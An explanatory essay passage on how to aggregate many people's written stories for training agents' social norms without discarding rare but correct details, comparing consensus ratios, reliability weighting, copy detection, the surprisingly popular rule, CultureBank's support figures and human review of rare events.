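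The test is much less sensitive to a small minority. Suppose the four nurses agree with each other as strongly as the 56 other writers do, but their answers are unrelated to everyone else's. The first factor would still be about 14 times the second, since 56 / 4 = 14. With a cut-off of 3, which some researchers use, the ratio would reveal such a minority only if it made up at least a quarter of the informants. The nurses' individual values on the first factor would be close to zero, so a designer should check those as well as the ratio.

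Recent work with language models gives another reason to be cautious about the ratio. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026) applied the cut-off of 3 to panels of four simulated people from each of 20 countries. Every panel passed with both models tested, and the median ratios were above 22. But the panels were split on roughly a tenth of the scenarios on average, and the panel from the most divided country was split on about a third.

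Pothugunta and Lalor (2026), in *Carefully Considering Culture*, compared World Values Survey answers from people in ten countries with answers from ten language models. On questions about corruption, the models' consensus matched the human one at least 80% of the time, but was stronger. On science and technology, it matched less than half the time, yet the models still agreed with each other more than people did. Part of this stronger agreement may arise because each model answered six versions of the prompt, and those answers are hardly independent. Pothugunta and Lalor also point out that a high competence score means closeness to the majority's pattern of answers and shouldn't be taken as better cultural knowledge.

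Cultural consensus theory requires answers to a common list of questions, which stories don't provide. The researchers could ask all 60 writers whether the symptom check is necessary. But if 56 of them said it wasn't, the method would almost certainly count that as the correct answer.

### Weighting writers by reliability

A designer might hope to keep the nurses' accounts by giving more weight to reliable people. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) showed how to estimate each observer's error rates when the true answers are unknown. Its example was patient records, and researchers now use the method to combine labels from crowd workers.

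The algorithm works out the most probable answers from the current error rates, then recalculates everyone's error rates by comparing their responses with those answers. It repeats both steps until the figures stop changing significantly.

Suppose all 60 people answer ten yes-or-no questions about heart attacks. Everyone gets eight right. On the other two, one of which is about the symptom check, the four nurses are right and the other 56 people are wrong. If the algorithm starts from the majority's answers, it rates the nurses 80% accurate and everyone else 100% accurate.

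The natural weight for a vote is log(accuracy / error rate). With natural logarithms, and with 100% treated as 99% to avoid dividing by zero, the next vote on the symptom check is

- against: 56 × 4.60 = 257
- in favour: 4 × 1.39 = 5.5

The majority led by 14 to 1 before the weighting and leads by about 46 to 1 after it. The nurses lose influence because they were right about the two questions that everybody else got wrong. (The full method estimates separate error rates for each true answer, but it has the same problem here.)

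Weighting people's votes by their accuracy on questions with known answers helps, but perhaps not enough. If the four nurses are 95% accurate and the other 56 people are 60% accurate, the weighted vote is 11.8 in favour and 22.7 against. The nurses would outvote the others only if the others were right about 55% of the time or less. Using only the nurses' answers on questions that require medical knowledge would be more effective.

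The weights also assume that people's errors are independent once the true answer and each person's error rates are fixed. A popular misconception, such as the belief that heart attacks always cause chest pain, breaks this assumption. *Large Language Models, Machine-Assisted Cultural Analytics, and the Agentic Turn* (2026) warns that panels of language models can likewise agree because of shared training data or cultural biases.

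*QuMAB* (2025) avoids averaging by predicting how each annotator would label an item, even when each has labelled only a few items. On two datasets, it predicted individual annotators' labels better than earlier methods did. A model like this could preserve the nurses' answers as a separate pattern. But it still needs several answers from each person, and most storytellers write only one account of an activity, which leaves out most possible events.

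### Discounting copies

Other methods give less weight to sources that seem to have copied. *Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) starts from the observation that there is usually one true answer and many false ones, so two independent sources will often share the true answer but rarely the same false one.

Dong and colleagues give an example in which five sources list where five researchers work. Only the first source is right about everyone. The fourth and fifth copied from the third and added a few mistakes, so a simple vote gets three of the five researchers wrong. Ignoring the two copies corrects two of those errors. The other three sources disagree about the remaining researcher, and they break this three-way tie by trusting the most accurate source.

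How much a shared answer suggests copying depends on whether the answer is true. Suppose independent sources are wrong 20% of the time, each question has ten possible wrong answers, and a copier takes 80% of its answers from the other source. The formula by Dong and colleagues then changes the odds of copying like this:

| Observation about two sources | Odds of copying multiply by |
|---|---|
| They share a true answer | 1.2 |
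| They share a false answer | 40 |
| They give different answers | 0.2 |

This counts against the nurses if the program takes the majority's answers as true. If two nurses answer ten open questions about heart attacks, agreeing with the majority on eight and giving the same minority answer on the other two, the calculated odds that one copied the other rise by a factor of about 6,900. Even an initial probability of 1 in 100 would rise to about 99%.

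Treating all three nurses who mentioned the symptom check as copiers of one another would reduce their combined support from 3 votes to 1.24, because the first would count as one vote, the second as 0.2 and the third as 0.04.

The discount has some merit, because if the nurses learned the check on the same course, their accounts are weaker evidence than three independent ones. But the course may well have been right. The method works best when the program can establish the truth from other sources before it looks for copies. It also suits stories better than a yes-or-no vote does in one respect, because a source doesn't have to address everything, and the program doesn't count silence as disagreement.

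### Answers that are more popular than people expect

The nurses might know that most people have never heard of the symptom check. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, use this kind of knowledge. They ask people to answer a question and predict how others will answer, then choose the answer that is more common than predicted.

Most people who were asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania said "yes" and expected nearly everyone to agree. Those who knew it wasn't (the capital is Harrisburg) expected to be in the minority. So people overestimated how many would say "yes", which made the correct answer, "no", the surprisingly popular one.

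An example shows why this works. Suppose 60% of people would say "yes" if the true answer were "no", and 90% would say "yes" if it were "yes". People know both figures but not which case they are in, so they predict a share between 60% and 90%. If the truth is "no", the actual share saying "yes" will be near 60%, below the predictions. Asking people how confident they are can't replace asking for predictions, because Prelec and colleagues constructed two questions with opposite correct answers for which ideal voters would produce the same votes and the same confidence.

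For the symptom check, suppose the researchers ask all 60 people whether a helper should do it, and the answers split as the stories did. The three who say "yes" guess that 10% of people will agree with them. The 57 who say "no" guess that 2% will say "yes". The average prediction is

(3 × 10% + 57 × 2%) / 60 = 2.4%

The actual share is 5%, so the rule keeps the check despite a majority of 95% against it.

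With such small shares, a few poor guesses can change the result. If five of the 57 have no idea and guess 50%, the average prediction rises to 6.4% and the rule drops the check. The rule can just as easily promote a mistake. Suppose three of 60 diners claim that people normally leave without paying and guess that 10% will agree, while everyone else guesses 1%. The average prediction is about 1.5%, below the actual 5%, so leaving without paying counts as surprisingly popular. The theory assumes that a minority answer reflects evidence, and these diners have none. Somebody who wants a particular answer to win can also submit a falsely low prediction for it, though Prelec and colleagues suggest paying people in a way that rewards honesty.

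Across 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. Its best result was on the capitals, with 48% fewer errors. For art, it lowered the share of votes needed to call a work expensive from 50% to about 25%. That is still five times the support for the symptom check.

Later results are less impressive. Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020) tested the rule on sports results and elections in three preregistered studies, reported in *Does the “surprisingly popular” method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*

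| Predictions | Majority vote correct | Surprisingly popular rule correct |
|---|---|---|
| American football, all students | 53.9% | 51.4% |
| American football, top scorers on a knowledge test | 59.0% | 60.2% |
| US elections, everyone | 79.1% | 80.0% |
| US elections, top scorers on a knowledge test | 79.6% | 82.7% |
| US elections, self-described experts | 77.3% | 71.8% |
| Basketball, mostly knowledgeable fans | 65.9% | 67.3% |

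Even the largest gain was three or four of 110 election races. In an earlier test on football, a majority vote was more accurate than the rule. Rutchick and colleagues conclude that the rule helps when the people are knowledgeable, and their results suggest testing people's knowledge instead of asking them to rate it. Predicting future events is also harder than the symptom check, because some of the relevant information doesn't exist yet.

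Stories don't contain the predictions that the rule needs, since a writer who describes helping a patient doesn't usually estimate how many other people would describe it the same way. The researchers would have to list the events from the first round and then ask people about each one. *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) extends the rule to rankings, which might help with the order of events, but people still have to make predictions.

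*Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) estimated the predictions from the answers themselves for groups of language models, using how often one model gives a certain answer given another model's answer. With these estimates, the rule was no better than a majority vote.

### Keeping the support figure

A system can also keep rare events and record how many people mentioned them. *CultureBank* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2024) came close to this with a database of customs drawn from 720,000 TikTok comments under the hashtags "#culturaldifference" and "#cultureshock". A classifier kept about 400,000 comments that seemed relevant.

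A language model then extracted the custom from each comment, including who does what and where, and marked whether the commenter agreed with it. The program grouped similar customs and recorded each group's support (the number of extracted descriptions) and agreement (the share of those descriptions that endorse the custom). For example, the entry that Norwegians eat sweets only on Saturdays has an agreement of 0.8.

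Agreement covers only the comments that mention the custom, so other comments don't lower it. An optional step can group opposing comments by rewriting "Japanese people don't tip" as "Japanese people tip" and changing the commenter's agreement from 1 to 0.

CultureBank still deletes any group with fewer than five descriptions, so it would delete the symptom check. The model that summarises each group is instructed to include only the "dominating opinion" when comments conflict, so a minority version can disappear even from a group that is kept. An automatic filter removes toxic content, and people review other content that the program flags as controversial.

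The minimum of five keeps many entries that a stricter rule would remove. Of the 1,169 entries that Shi and colleagues set aside for testing, 924 had a support of 20 or less. Language models did worse on these entries. GPT-4, for example, scored 65.0 on them, compared with 75.8 on entries with a support above 50. So the rarer entries may be the most useful to keep, if they are true.

Self-reported customs are difficult to fact-check, so Shi and colleagues tested whether related information could be found online. Four people checked a sample of 200 entries and found such information for 93.3% of the TikTok entries. Shi and colleagues also note that people tend to post about customs that surprised them, so the database has the same reporting bias as other unprompted text.

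If CultureBank's minimum were three, the symptom check would have a support of 3 and an agreement of 1.0. But three diners who describe leaving without paying, and think everyone does it, would produce the same two figures. Agreement is measured only among people who mention a custom, so it can reveal a dispute but not a mistake that nobody else thought to deny.

Other projects have started to publish disagreement. *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens* (2025) criticises six collections of norms and moral judgments for treating majority votes as correct answers. One of them, Social Chemistry 101, collected people's varied explanations but trained models on the most common answers. *ScopeBench* releases all three votes on each norm it kept and flags the 85 norms with a two-to-one split, though users can't examine the norms that its agreement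 rule removed.

### Treating missing events as unknown

Even if the figure is kept, an agent still has to decide what to do with an event that hardly anyone mentioned. In the symptom-check example, three writers are in favour, none are against and 57 are silent. The check's true share could be anywhere from 5%, if all the silent writers would skip it, to 100%, if they would all do it. We can't tell from the stories where in that range it lies.

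The researchers could ask some of the silent writers. If four of ten said they would do the check, a rough estimate of its share would be

(3 + 57 × 0.4) / 60 = 43%

This is probably too high, because asking about a sensible precaution suggests the answer. Asking "What else would you do?" is safer, though it will miss things people don't think of.

An agent could also treat missing events as unknown. If Quixote gave unlisted actions a reward of 0 instead of −1, an agent would no longer be penalized for asking about milder symptoms, but it would not be rewarded either. It would also no longer be penalized for stealing. In Pharmacy World with the purchase missing, buying and stealing would both score 0, so the agent would have no reason to prefer buying.

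A better rule would depend on what the unknown action could do. An agent can safely ask an extra question without permission, but it should check with a person before it takes something, gives a drug or does anything else it can't undo. Somebody has to decide which actions belong in each group, because an action's support figure doesn't show whether it can be undone.

### Sending rare events to a person

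The same judgment about consequences can decide which rare events a person should read. This takes less work than it may seem. In the earlier example of 100 possible slips and 20 rare true events, a threshold of four would remove roughly these:

| Mentions | Expected slips | Expected true events |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.9 | 4.6 |
| 2 | 9.9 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 33.2 | 2.9 |

An event with three mentions is more than twice as likely to be true as to be a slip, so a reviewer who read only those six or seven events would recover nearly five true ones. Reading everything with one mention takes far longer and recovers fewer. The designer should also send the reviewer any event that people need to know about to prevent serious harm, however few accounts mention it. A single mention of a nut allergy should be reviewed before three mentions of a song.

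A program could make that first selection by looking for mentions of medicines, injuries, money or weapons. It should send anything doubtful to a reviewer, who can reject a false alarm in seconds but will never see an event that the program left out. CultureBank already combines automatic flags with human review to remove bad content, and a story filter would use the same combination to rescue good content.

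Reviewers can judge better if writers explain themselves. For *Beyond Cultural Knowledge* (2026), annotators from five Arab regions rated how culturally appropriate language models' responses were, from 1 to 5. Each of the 50 responses with the most disagreement received both a 1 and a 5, and in almost all cases both annotators gave a coherent reason. The researchers counted the few ratings whose reasons didn't support them as errors. Most of the other disagreements came from different standards, such as whether a response should take an explicit Arab-Islamic position or give an even-handed account.

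A filter that used only the ratings might have treated the less common ones as carelessness. Similarly, a nurse could explain that some patients have heart attacks without crushing chest pain, and a reviewer could check that. Eli would have more trouble explaining why diners should leave without paying. But a careful attacker could invent a plausible reason, so the reviewer has to check whether the reason is true as well as plausible.

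The reviewer also has to know the subject, unlike most of the people who repaired the bank-robbery stories. One cardiologist would be more useful for reviewing the heart-attack accounts than another 60 members of the public, because a reviewer who also believes that every heart attack causes chest pain will see the symptom check as a mistake.
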